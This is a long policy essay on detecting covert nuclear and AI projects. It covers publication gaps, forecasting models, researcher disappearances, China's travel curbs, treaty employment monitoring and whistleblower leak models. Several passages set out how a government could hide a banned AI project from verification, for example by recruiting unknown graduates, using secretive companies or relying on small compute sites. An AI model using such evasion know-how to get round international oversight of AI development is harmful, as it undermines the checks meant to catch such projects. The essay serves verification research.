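Joske (2018), in *Picking flowers, making honey*, examined the foreign collaborations of scientists from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. His publisher, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), says the PLA sent more than 2,500 scientists to train and work in foreign universities between 2007 and 2017. According to Inside Higher Ed, he found that the number of papers PLA scientists wrote with foreign co-authors had increased steadily since 2008.

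The Washington Times (2018) quotes his finding that most of the scientists appeared open about where they came from. But some used misleading historical names for their institutions, and others named institutes that did not exist. For example, scientists from the PLA Rocket Force Engineering University reportedly claimed to be from the "Xi’an Research Institute of High Technology", which seemed to exist only on paper.

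Investigators can detect an invented institute because a real one leaves traces besides the addresses on its papers. It advertises jobs, admits students, buys equipment and has a building people can visit. Earlier papers by former co-authors may also list the scientist's real employer. Checking this takes time, but a false address is stronger evidence of concealment than a gap in publications, since few innocent scientists invent an employer.

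It is still weak evidence of a covert programme. The Rocket Force university was a known military institution, and the false name hid the employer rather than the existence of Chinese missile research. People who used the name may mainly have wanted to get into foreign universities that would have hesitated to admit them. Joske's finding that most were open also suggests that military scientists often keep publishing, as the Soviet chemist Petrov did in the 1940s. The 0.6 in the worked example may therefore be too high for many kinds of military research.

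### Forecasting the next paper

Researchers at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have tried to automate this kind of analysis. For *Learning Global Proliferation Expertise Evolution Using AI-Driven Analytics and Public Information* (2022), Glenski, Ayton and colleagues collected more than four terabytes of scientific literature by searching for 638 nuclear terms in English, Russian, Korean and Arabic, but not Chinese. Removing obviously unrelated subjects such as medical imaging cut the largest collections by between 41 and 78 per cent.

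Glenski and colleagues also had to work out which authors were the same person, since a name like "J. Jones", their example, could belong to many people. Mistakes in this matching can create or hide a gap in a scientist's record. If a database splits one scientist into two because she starts spelling her name differently, she can appear to have stopped publishing. If it merges two people with the same name, one can stop publishing unnoticed because the other's papers fill the gap. Glenski and colleagues had software suggest matches and a person check them, which is sensible but slow for monitoring a whole country. They left prediction to future work.

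Horawalavithana, Ayton and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities*, built a model to predict whom scientists would work with, where, and on what. For the nuclear field, they trained it on papers from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on papers from 2020 and 2021. In each test, the model ranked the true answer against 200 wrong ones chosen at random. In the Web of Science data, it ranked the correct co-author in the top ten 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent by chance.

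The model's predictions were a real improvement on guessing, but the task is easier than it sounds. About 99 per cent of the nuclear collaborations were between established scientists, and most repeated earlier partnerships, so the model could do well by predicting that past collaborators would work together again. In the nuclear field, Chinese collaborations were the hardest to predict.

The study's introduction mentions the value of knowing when scientists "start or stop publishing about specific technologies", but the method was badly suited to detecting those who stop. To reduce noise, the team kept only authors with at least 20 papers in the Web of Science between 2015 and 2021, or at least 15 in Scopus, another large index. A scientist who published three papers a year from 2015 to 2018 and then stopped would have had twelve, too few for either dataset. The tests also scored the model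 only on links that later appeared in print.

Such a model could still help an analyst look for missing papers. If it predicts that a laboratory will publish eight papers next year and none appears, the shortfall measures how surprising the silence is given the laboratory's usual output. The analyst would then have to check how often similar shortfalls occur in places with no secret project.

Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning based Bayesian Goal Inference Method*, tried to infer what authors were working towards. They chose a civilian project, the OPAL research reactor in Australia, and a 2008 paper about its cooling equipment. They sorted earlier papers by five of the 2008 paper's authors into ten topics to make a kind of map, and traced each author's path across it. From part of the path, the method had to pick which of four destinations the author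 was heading for, one of which was the OPAL paper.

It picked correctly after two steps for three of the five authors. For the other two, the answer became clear only two or three steps before the end, and for one of these a second destination looked equally likely. Random guessing among four destinations would get at least three of five right about one time in ten, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. The five also co-authored the same paper, so their paths were probably not independent.

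"Early" here means predicting a paper a few steps ahead, which is different from predicting a reactor. The reactor started up in August 2006 and opened in 2007, a year before the paper that the method was trying to predict. A later version of the work, *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications* (Thomas, Weems and colleagues, 2024), fairly describes it as a proof of concept that might help analysts decide what to investigate further.

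A state hiding a weapons project can use the same tools to see which of its own papers would attract attention. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) is aptly subtitled "The Technological Arms Race for (In)visibility".

### What international inspectors read

The IAEA uses open literature more narrowly, to check what governments have told it. Under the Additional Protocol, which many states have accepted since 1997, a government must describe its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when the work involves no nuclear material. The agency's staff can compare this description with published papers and ask the government about any paper on a subject it did not declare.

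This has worked at least once. In 2004 the agency's staff read papers by current and former Egyptian atomic energy scientists and found signs of unreported uranium experiments. Egypt then acknowledged failures to report. The clue in this case was published papers, whereas in America in 1942 it was their absence.

Researchers have proposed going further. Glenski and colleagues cite papers from the agency's 2014 safeguards symposium, including one on using open sources to analyse the ways a state might obtain material for a bomb. The agency keeps most of its analysis of individual countries confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how often its reading produces no useful finding.

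### When the record itself closes

All these methods assume that an analyst can see the papers that exist. In the spring of 2023 the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), China's main academic database, told foreign universities that it would suspend access to several collections, including dissertations and conference proceedings. It cited Chinese rules on sending data abroad.

Dissertations are a particular loss because they usually name the supervisor and the laboratory, and often describe equipment in more detail than a journal article would. They can also help readers notice that a professor has stopped taking students. Foreign researchers can still read the many Chinese papers in international journals, but authors and their employers chose to show them those papers.

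Silence is less informative when foreigners lose access to publications, because groups with and without secret projects both become harder to see. In the first example, suppose that half of the groups that are still publishing become invisible to foreigners. A group with a project then seems silent with probability 0.8, and a group without one with probability 0.55. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 6 to about 1.5, so a silence raises a 1 per cent prior to only about 1.5 per cent. An analyst who compared Chinese dissertations before and after April 2023 without knowing about the change in access might wrongly infer that researchers across the country had moved into secret work.

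### A test on unknown programmes

These studies all examined programmes that the researchers already knew about. North Korea had carried out nuclear tests before the studies of its scientists appeared, and OPAL was never secret. In 2016 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies advertised a seminar on networks of weapons scientists in Iran and Pakistan, whose programmes were already well documented.

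A fairer test would use the scientific literature up to 1985 from about 30 countries, including some whose secret projects came to light later, such as Iraq and Taiwan. Researchers would remove the countries' names and ask people or software to pick out the suspicious countries. The results would give the rates of correct detections and false alarms needed to calculate the likelihood ratio.

Even with names removed, a nuclear physicist could probably recognise Iraq's laboratories from their work. Too few programmes have been exposed to estimate the detection rate precisely. The false-alarm rate, which matters more, is easier to measure because most countries and laboratories have no secret weapons project. But some apparent false alarms might be correct, because a country counted as innocent might have run a project that nobody has yet exposed.

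## Would AI researchers' movements reveal a secret AI project?

A secret artificial intelligence (AI) project would have to recruit from a fairly small group. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number of people relevant to frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, in the thousands or tens of thousands. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt development of AI that far surpasses people until someone can build it safely, and he was studying how governments could check that nobody continued in secret.

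Following AI researchers individually sounds practical because there are so few of them, and it would probably expose a project that quickly took many well-known researchers out of their usual jobs. But an analyst would see little change if a government recruited slowly, hired unknown graduates, or gave the work to a company whose staff already say little about what they do. Automation may also reduce the number of people a project needs.

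### How many people, and where they work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The estimate starts from the 2,708 people whom six companies credited for a recent model, ranging from 168 for Kimi K2, by the Chinese company Moonshot, to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. It was rounded up because Anthropic, xAI and some others disclose too little to count, so almost half of the 5,000 is a guess. Companies may also differ in whom they credit, and a long list may include people who helped only briefly.

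Scher and colleagues also mention a common belief that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier AI. David Luan, then head of Amazon's general AI lab, said in 2025 he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" (computing power) to develop a frontier model. At the other extreme, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge.

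A government that wanted to overtake the leading companies would need some of those few hundred people. A government willing to copy published methods a year or two late could use much less prominent researchers, and an analyst who watched only the famous names would miss them.

Datasets on where researchers work have improved, but they are built from publications. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, and that Peking and Tsinghua universities lead the ranking. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* says that Carnegie China, a think tank, tracked 10,280 researchers whose work was accepted by NeurIPS, a leading annual AI conference. The sample therefore excludes people who build models at companies and never submit papers. If American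 companies publish less than Chinese universities do, part of China's lead may reflect differences in publishing rather than in where researchers work.

In a 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart counted 356 authors on the seven main papers from DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, compared with 223 on the first five a year earlier. A key team of 31 appears on all seven. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China.

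The 85 authors without known affiliations are at least as interesting to someone looking for a secret project. In the 2025 version of the study, the Hoover Institution researchers could trace 201 of the 223 authors, so the untraced share has grown from about a tenth to almost a quarter, perhaps because DeepSeek hires young people who have not published before. All of these authors put their names on widely read papers, and staff who never publish would be much harder to trace.

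Citations are also a poor way to identify important researchers. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations in 2025 and 681 a year later, partly because other researchers quickly took up the company's work. A 2024 list of the world's 500 most-cited researchers would probably have left out most of DeepSeek's staff, who were then doing the work that made them famous.

### Proposals to monitor employment

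Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban research that brings superhuman AI closer. Article IX would check compliance partly through "monitoring of the employment status" of researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on related ones. Each government would also have an agency that keeps in touch with such researchers in its own country. The United States and China would conduct interviews and provide auditors to work inside high-risk organisations.

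The draft does not specify the procedure. It would presumably start with a register of researchers and their employers, which inspectors could compare with published work and financial records. If a researcher disappeared, inspectors under such a treaty could ask the government where the person works and check the answer, whereas an outside analyst could only guess at the reason. The IAEA already checks governments' declarations about nuclear research in a similar way.

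Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which dates from 1994 and aimed to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work and in touch with foreign colleagues. It relied on incentives, which they suggest could also help with AI researchers who lose their jobs because of the treaty. Matching their former salaries would cost far more than it did in Russia in the 1990s, but there would probably be fewer people to support.

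The register would be least reliable for researchers on covert projects, who matter most. A government could enter false employers for them, as some Chinese military scientists did on their papers, though a false entry would at least give inspectors something specific to check. Researchers could also keep a genuine job and do secret work on the side. Scher suggests detecting this with the methods companies use to check whether employees secretly have a second job, such as reviewing network activity and entry logs. That could work in a declared laboratory, but not at a site that inspectors don't know about.

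Few other proposals include employment monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only two of which include it. These are the draft treaty and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), and Aaron Scher is the first author of both. Five of the eight protect whistleblowers. Scher's 2026 catalogue of 28 mechanisms does not list employment monitoring separately. The closest entry is intelligence gathering on people and organisations already thought to be high-risk, which could include financial records that show hiring.

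Koopmanschap and Barten sort the proposals by whether they keep monitored chips under control, stop new chips from escaping monitoring, or find hidden chips. They put employment monitoring in the last group because its main use would be to lead inspectors to a secret data centre. They expect such methods to work less well as sites get smaller, because smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

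Physical evidence also weakens as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten, who measure sites in H100s, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, judge that satellites can usually find a site with the equivalent of 10,000 or more if nobody is hiding it. The cooling equipment at a site with about 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Analysts would therefore most need evidence from people when sites are small, but small sites employ the fewest people.

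Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that evidence from people could still expose a project that spread its computing across hundreds of small sites, because it would need many accomplices. This is plausible for large training runs, but not for research that fits in one room. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out around half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on less computing power than eight H100s provide, an amount he considers effectively undetectable. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually need far more chips.

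### A hundred people missing from ten thousand

Suppose the pool contains 10,000 people, and 15 per cent of them drop out of view each year because they change jobs, stop publishing or leave the field. An analyst would lose sight of 1,500 people in a normal year. If a secret project takes 100, the number rises to about 1,585 rather than 1,600, because 15 of the 100 would have dropped out anyway.

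An increase of 85 is easy to miss. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 36 in either direction, and the underlying rate will not stay at exactly 15 per cent. If a large company stopped putting researchers' names on its papers and this raised the rate to 16 per cent, the count would go up by 100 without any secret project.

If all 100 people instead come from a group of 500 leading researchers, the number who disappear would rise from 75 in a normal year to about 160 in a year with the project. The normal count typically varies by only about 8 by chance, and the normal rate of disappearance would have to rise from 15 to 32 per cent to produce the same increase without a project.

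| How the project recruits | Missing in a normal year | Missing with the project | Share of the missing who are on the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people from the whole pool of 10,000 | 1,500 | About 1,585 | 6 per cent |
| 100 people from the leading 500 | 75 | About 160 | 63 per cent |
| 25 people a year from the leading 500 | 75 | About 96 in the first year | 26 per cent |
| 100 new graduates from outside the pool | 1,500 | 1,500 | None |

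An intelligence service could investigate all 160 people in the second row, and its suspicions would be right for more than half of them. If the project recruited over four years, as in the third row, the count would rise by about 21 in the first year. That increase would be noticeable if the normal rate is very stable, but a poor year for research funding could also cause it. New graduates would not appear in the count, and DeepSeek's example suggests that a company can do excellent work with people who have short records.

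The 15 per cent is an assumption, and there is no agreed list of the leading 500. An analyst might do better to watch an established team. If the 31 people who appear on all seven DeepSeek papers were missing from the eighth, the change would be obvious. They might have moved to a secret project or joined a competitor, or the company might have stopped listing authors, but 31 people are few enough for an analyst to investigate.

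A treaty would at first make it harder to notice researchers disappearing into a secret project. Scher estimates informally that a ban would cut the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If the number of people fell as much as the effort, at least 9,000 of the 10,000 would leave the field. Publishing prohibited research would also violate the draft treaty, so papers on those subjects would stop everywhere at once. This would be the best time for a government to hide 100 people. A few years later, with most former researchers settled in other jobs, a disappearance would be easier to notice.

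### Company secrecy and ordinary moves

Companies that build frontier models have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret, because competitors can copy published techniques. Scher assumes that outsiders could learn only what is available in the open-source community, which is perhaps several months behind the leading companies. Some companies also seem to disclose little about their staff, since Scher and colleagues could not find enough information to count the technical contributors at Anthropic or xAI. That shows secrecy at one point in time but does not measure how much publication has declined.

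A government might not have to move AI researchers to start a secret project, because those with the rarest skills now work at companies that already withhold results. Unlike the American physicists of 1942, they could keep their employer and offices while an agency made part of the company's work secret. An analyst would see no departures and little change in publications, and would have to look instead for people who no longer appeared in the credits of new models.

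Chinese companies have been more open. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) attributes much of their worldwide success to publishing their models' architectures and weights, the numbers a model learns in training. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export would require a licence or be banned. It told companies to register any such exports immediately, while it considered comments.

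China's proposed export curbs cover 23 AI technologies, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). They would restrict exports of core technology from very large models trained on sensitive data, and from models that rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Research already in the public domain would be exempt, so companies might publish early to qualify, or publish less until they know how officials will apply the rules. If Chinese papers on large models became rarer in 2027, the export rules would be a more likely explanation than a secret project.

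Researchers also change employers for ordinary reasons. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) used publication data to measure how AI researchers moved from universities to companies, and raised the concern that these moves could drain talent from public research. This method works well while people keep publishing under their new affiliation, but researchers who publish less after joining a company may vanish from the data.

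Some people hide their moves for business reasons. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese AI founders are still moving to Singapore, partly to reach American investors, but have become more discreet about it. Some start companies with at least one co-founder who is not a Chinese citizen. For a year or so, a foreign analyst might struggle to tell a founder who quietly moved to Singapore from one who joined a secret laboratory near Beijing.

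### China's exit restrictions

An exit restriction requires a person to get official permission before leaving the country. China has long applied exit restrictions to nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, and it extended them to private AI companies in 2026. The change was gradual. In March 2025 the government reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their travel plans.

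In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that important AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before going abroad. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the Straits Times' republication of the report, explains that officials choose people by their importance to the country and not just by their seniority or employer. Those who had learned that the rule applied to them included company founders, researchers and executives, but it was unclear how many people it covered.

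The restrictions came amid concern about losing technology. Meta had agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. The Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the deal and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. Bloomberg's sources said the travel rules were not necessarily linked to that case.

Broader rules took effect on 15 September 2026. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that China's government can now ban people from leaving if it considers them a danger to "industrial or technological security", or if they break technology import and export rules. People who break the law abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that officials can define these offences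 vaguely and that outsiders will learn only from actual cases how the government uses the rules.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* adds that the government plans to put more people on the list over time. It was again unclear whether the rule applied to the families of everyone already restricted.

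Travel restrictions could help an analyst identify important researchers, because officials know who has access to sensitive work, whereas outsiders have to rely on citations and lists of authors. If a little-known engineer at a minor institute suddenly needed permission to travel, that would be more informative than the same news about the founder of a famous company. But the list of restricted people is secret, so foreigners would learn that someone was on it only if that person cancelled a trip or told somebody. The government may also restrict people for purely commercial reasons.

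On the other hand, the restrictions make absence from foreign events normal. Suppose that 90 per cent of people on a secret project would avoid foreign conferences, and that before 2026 only 15 per cent of other leading Chinese researchers did. Someone on the project would then be six times as likely to be absent as another leading researcher. If the travel rules raise the share of other researchers who stay away to 60 per cent, someone on the project is only one and a half times as likely to be absent. Iraq's wartime travel limits made Jaffar's absence from CERN hard to interpret for the same reason.

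The loss probably outweighs the gain, at least for analysts who work from public information. An intelligence service that obtained the list would be much better placed. Analysts without it could look at events inside China, which people on the list can attend without permission to travel abroad. It is still unusual for someone to disappear from domestic conferences as well as foreign ones. A spouse who stops travelling adds little evidence, because the same order may explain both absences.

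The rules may also be encouraging people to leave. Bloomberg suggested in May that ambitious engineers might have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. By late 2026, several new arrivals in Singapore had told Hindustan Times that the reported restrictions on relatives were a reason not to go back. A few of them might know something worth telling, but their departures also cause more false alarms for an analyst who counts missing researchers.

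### When software does the research

If AI systems take over most AI research, a project will need fewer scarce experts. Scher expects that by the time a treaty takes effect, AI systems will probably do a substantial share of the work and possibly all of it. Most of this research now requires both human experts and chips. Scher argues that once AI systems are capable enough, a developer will need only the chips.

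If ten people with good software could do the work of the 100 in the example above, and all ten came from the leading 500, the number who disappeared in a year would rise from 75 to about 84. That count typically varies by 8 by chance, so an analyst would have no reason to suspect anything.

The companies' own figures suggest that automation is advancing quickly but has not reached that point. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

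That same month OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

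In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave AI systems the research questions from two unpublished papers. The systems did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A test of only two papers is weak evidence of how often such systems fail, but it supports the companies' admission that research still needs human judgement.

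The company figures measure the share of work that software does, not how few people could run a frontier project, which is what matters for personnel signals. A company whose software leads a quarter of its research may keep all its staff and do more research. Companies that want to raise money also have reason to emphasise progress, although they may play it down when regulators are watching.

In the meantime, if software could do the routine engineering while people still chose what to work on, a secret project would mainly need researchers with good judgement, who are more likely to be among the well-known few hundred. The project would take fewer people, but each absence would be a stronger clue. This advantage for detection would last only until software could also choose the problems.

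A project run largely by software would still need computing power, so analysts would have to rely more on tracking chips, electricity and buildings. How much computing it would need is disputed. If large experiments are essential, the project would need a data centre big enough that satellites might find it, but if small experiments are enough, it could be very hard to find by any method. Scher notes that governments could monitor AI systems with fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people would raise, but AI systems are also easy to copy, and the smaller ones can run on ordinary computers.

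Automation could also put many researchers out of work, which would make the remaining personnel evidence harder to interpret. If the share of the leading 500 who drop out of view each year rose from 15 to 30 per cent, 150 would disappear annually even without a secret project. An analyst who still expected 75 would see almost the same increase as if a government had secretly recruited 100 of the 500.

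## Would someone inside a secret AI project speak out?

Someone inside a secret AI project can reveal it even if no outsider notices that researchers are missing. The chance grows with the number of people who know the secret and the time they have to keep it. If 100,000 people knew, somebody would very probably talk within five years. For a project of 500, past scandals suggest a chance of anywhere from 1 to 44 per cent. A government could probably lower that chance by picking those 500 for their loyalty and keeping their families at home.

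### How fast secrets leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that each insider has the same small probability p of leaking in any year, by accident or on purpose, and that a single leak exposes the secret. If N people know it, the probability that at least one of them leaks in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes used this as a yearly rate, so the probability L that the secret is out after t years is

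L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), after about six years. Peter Buxtun revealed that the US Public Health Service had withheld penicillin from men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, for about 25 years. Frederic Whitehurst exposed faulty forensic science at the FBI about six years after the bureau learned of it. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated p from that. PRISM gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case the highest, about 245 in a million.

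With the lowest value and 1,000 insiders, the yearly rate is about 0.0041. Over five years that adds up to about 0.02, so L is about 2 per cent. With 100,000 insiders, the yearly rate is about 0.34 and L is about 81 per cent.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in five years, lowest p | Chance of exposure in five years, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 500 | 1 per cent | 44 per cent |
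| 1,000 | 2 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 10,000 | 18 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 100,000 | 81 per cent | 99 per cent |

A team that builds a frontier model would be close to the second row. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Such lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres.

The formula understates the risk for very large groups. Its yearly leak rate, 1 − (1 − p)^N, can never exceed 1, so it gives a secret at most a 63 per cent chance of coming out in its first year, even if a million people share it. If insiders leak independently, the chance that all N stay silent for t years is (1 − p)^(Nt), which raises the chance of a leak in the case of 100,000 insiders from 81 to 87 per cent. For 1,000 insiders and the lowest p, the two versions agree.

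Grimes has corrected a different mistake. In his original paper, when a secret's insiders died off over time, the probability of exposure rose for some years and then fell, even though an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk over time, so the total can only rise. The formula for a constant number of insiders stays the same.

The value of p is a much bigger problem. As Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Grimes could only study secrets that had come out, and nobody can count the ones that haven't. If nine programmes like PRISM are still secret for every one that an insider has revealed, the true p is roughly a tenth of what PRISM alone suggests.

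On the other hand, Grimes assumed that all 30,000 NSA staff knew about PRISM. If only 1,000 did, p is 30 times higher, and a secret shared by 1,000 people has a 44 per cent chance of coming out in five years rather than 2 per cent. Grimes thinks that generous assumptions like this one outweigh the bias from studying exposed secrets. He may be right, but he has no data on hidden secrets to show it. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called his values "completely unsupportable". That is a fair criticism of any single percentage, but the model still shows how strongly the risk depends on the number of people who know.

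*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later application of the model, describes leaking as "memoryless", meaning that someone who has kept a secret for ten years is as likely to reveal it tomorrow as someone who learned it last week. But real insiders may be more likely to talk at particular times, such as after a dismissal or on a trip abroad, as Vanunu and Pasechnik did. A government that avoided dismissals and foreign trips could therefore keep p low.

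A leak also does not always expose a secret. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). If all of them had known its purpose for three years, the formula would give a 71 per cent chance of exposure, but most did not know. Fuchs knew and told the Soviet Union, but the American public learned nothing until Hiroshima. Whether that counts as exposure depends on who needed to find out. Under an AI treaty, a leak to a rival government might be enough, if the rival believed it. Hagen notes that even apparent confessions often fail to convince people, because false ones are common.

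### Who speaks out

The model leaves out what makes a person talk. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, and a fifth of them concern intelligence work. Where the sources were unclear, the study gives a range.

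At least 27 of the 30 were insiders, and about four in five of those were executives or mid-level employees. At least 26 appeared to have a moral motive. At least a third also held a grudge, and about a quarter had a financial motive. Their employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 per cent of them, and at least four received death threats. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half began by telling someone inside their own organisation, but by their last report at least 83 per cent had reported outside it.

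Some of these findings are encouraging for anyone hoping to expose a covert project, because senior and mid-level staff know more than junior ones and moral motives do not depend on a reward. But Beri and Baker concede that their sample contains only people who spoke out successfully and became well known. The sample therefore cannot show how many others knew and said nothing.

The FBI case suggests that silence is common. According to Grimes, a later official review found that at least 26 of the 28 analysts who compared hairs had given misleading testimony. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about the laboratory between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. An insider may object for years before any outsider hears about it.

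Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to their choice of famous cases. Anonymity looks much more common in the AI industry. *Anonymous Sources*, by AIWI, a group that helps insiders at AI companies, covers 30 selected anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. That is more than all the named cases AIWI had documented over almost a decade. Most of the sources went to the press, alone or in groups, some of 30 or more people. In April 2025, for example, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing process revealed that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days.

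Because AIWI selected the cases, the count cannot show how often AI staff leak. The cases do show that staff leak readily about companies whose existence and general business are publicly known. None of the 16 safety cases exposed a hidden laboratory or a secret model programme. The closest concerned a government's covert use of AI. Nearly 20 people told Reuters about the activities of a US government cost-cutting team, which was reportedly using xAI's chatbot Grok to scan federal workers' messages for hostility to Donald Trump. The Environmental Protection Agency denied the claims.

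Employers are also getting better at finding the source of a leak. In February 2026 a single anonymous source revealed that OpenAI had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents. The security team gave it news articles, and it searched for employees who had access to the leaked information. The tool did not stop this source from leaking. A government could monitor a small project much more closely, and it could threaten leakers with prison as well as dismissal.

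### AI staff and bomb scientists

Many scientists at Los Alamos had a strong reason to keep quiet, because they were at war and feared a German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in 1944 when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb effort, but he still kept the secret. A government could give AI researchers a similar reason by pointing to a foreign rival. But AI researchers have heard experts argue for years that their work could kill everyone, and a moral objection was by far the most common motive for speaking out in Beri and Baker's cases.

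AI engineers can also leave more easily than wartime physicists could. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a start-up instead. People who can easily find another job have less to fear from dismissal. But high pay can discourage disclosure. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone with such prospects could lose a lot by becoming known as an informer in a small, close-knit industry.

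Daily life in a secret AI project would also be less restricted for most staff than it was at Los Alamos, where staff lived on the site and security officers monitored their letters and restricted whom they could talk to. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that only the small groups who work directly on the most advanced models would need the strictest controls. Everyone else could go home in the evening and would have many more chances to talk.

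Other differences make AI staff less likely to speak out. Fuchs was a committed communist who wanted the Soviet Union to have the bomb, and few AI researchers seem to feel such loyalty to a foreign cause. People with access to the whole design at Los Alamos also knew they were making a weapon, whereas an AI researcher might not realise there is anything to report, because a forbidden experiment may look much like a permitted one. Beri and Baker recommend an advice service partly for people in this position.

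A treaty would give AI staff new reasons both to speak out and to stay silent. Work on the Manhattan Project was legal, whereas Scher expects an agreement to criminalise and stigmatise restricted AI research. That would deter many people from joining a covert project. Those who joined anyway would be committing a crime, and could not safely report the project unless the treaty promised them immunity. Complicity does not always keep people quiet, though, since between 20 and 33 per cent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had taken part in the wrongdoing they reported.

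### What the law protects

The best-known American whistleblower programme rewards people who report breaches of securities law. Section 922 of the Dodd-Frank Act forbids employers to retaliate against them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions it collects. Scher notes that the SEC has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

Some laws specifically protect AI whistleblowers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, if their job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. In Europe, the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. But the directive leaves the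 protection of classified information to national law, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes.

These laws would be little help to someone on a classified government project. In the United States, a separate law, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees of Congress. It does not allow them to tell a newspaper or a foreign inspector. If the president and the committees had approved a covert project, an insider would have no one else they could legally tell.

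### How a treaty could use insiders

Proposals for an AI treaty would therefore give insiders a legal way to tell foreign inspectors. Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe three layers of verification that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. All three depend on the difficulty of keeping a large group lying. Baker also co-wrote the study of 30 cases, so the two works are not independent.

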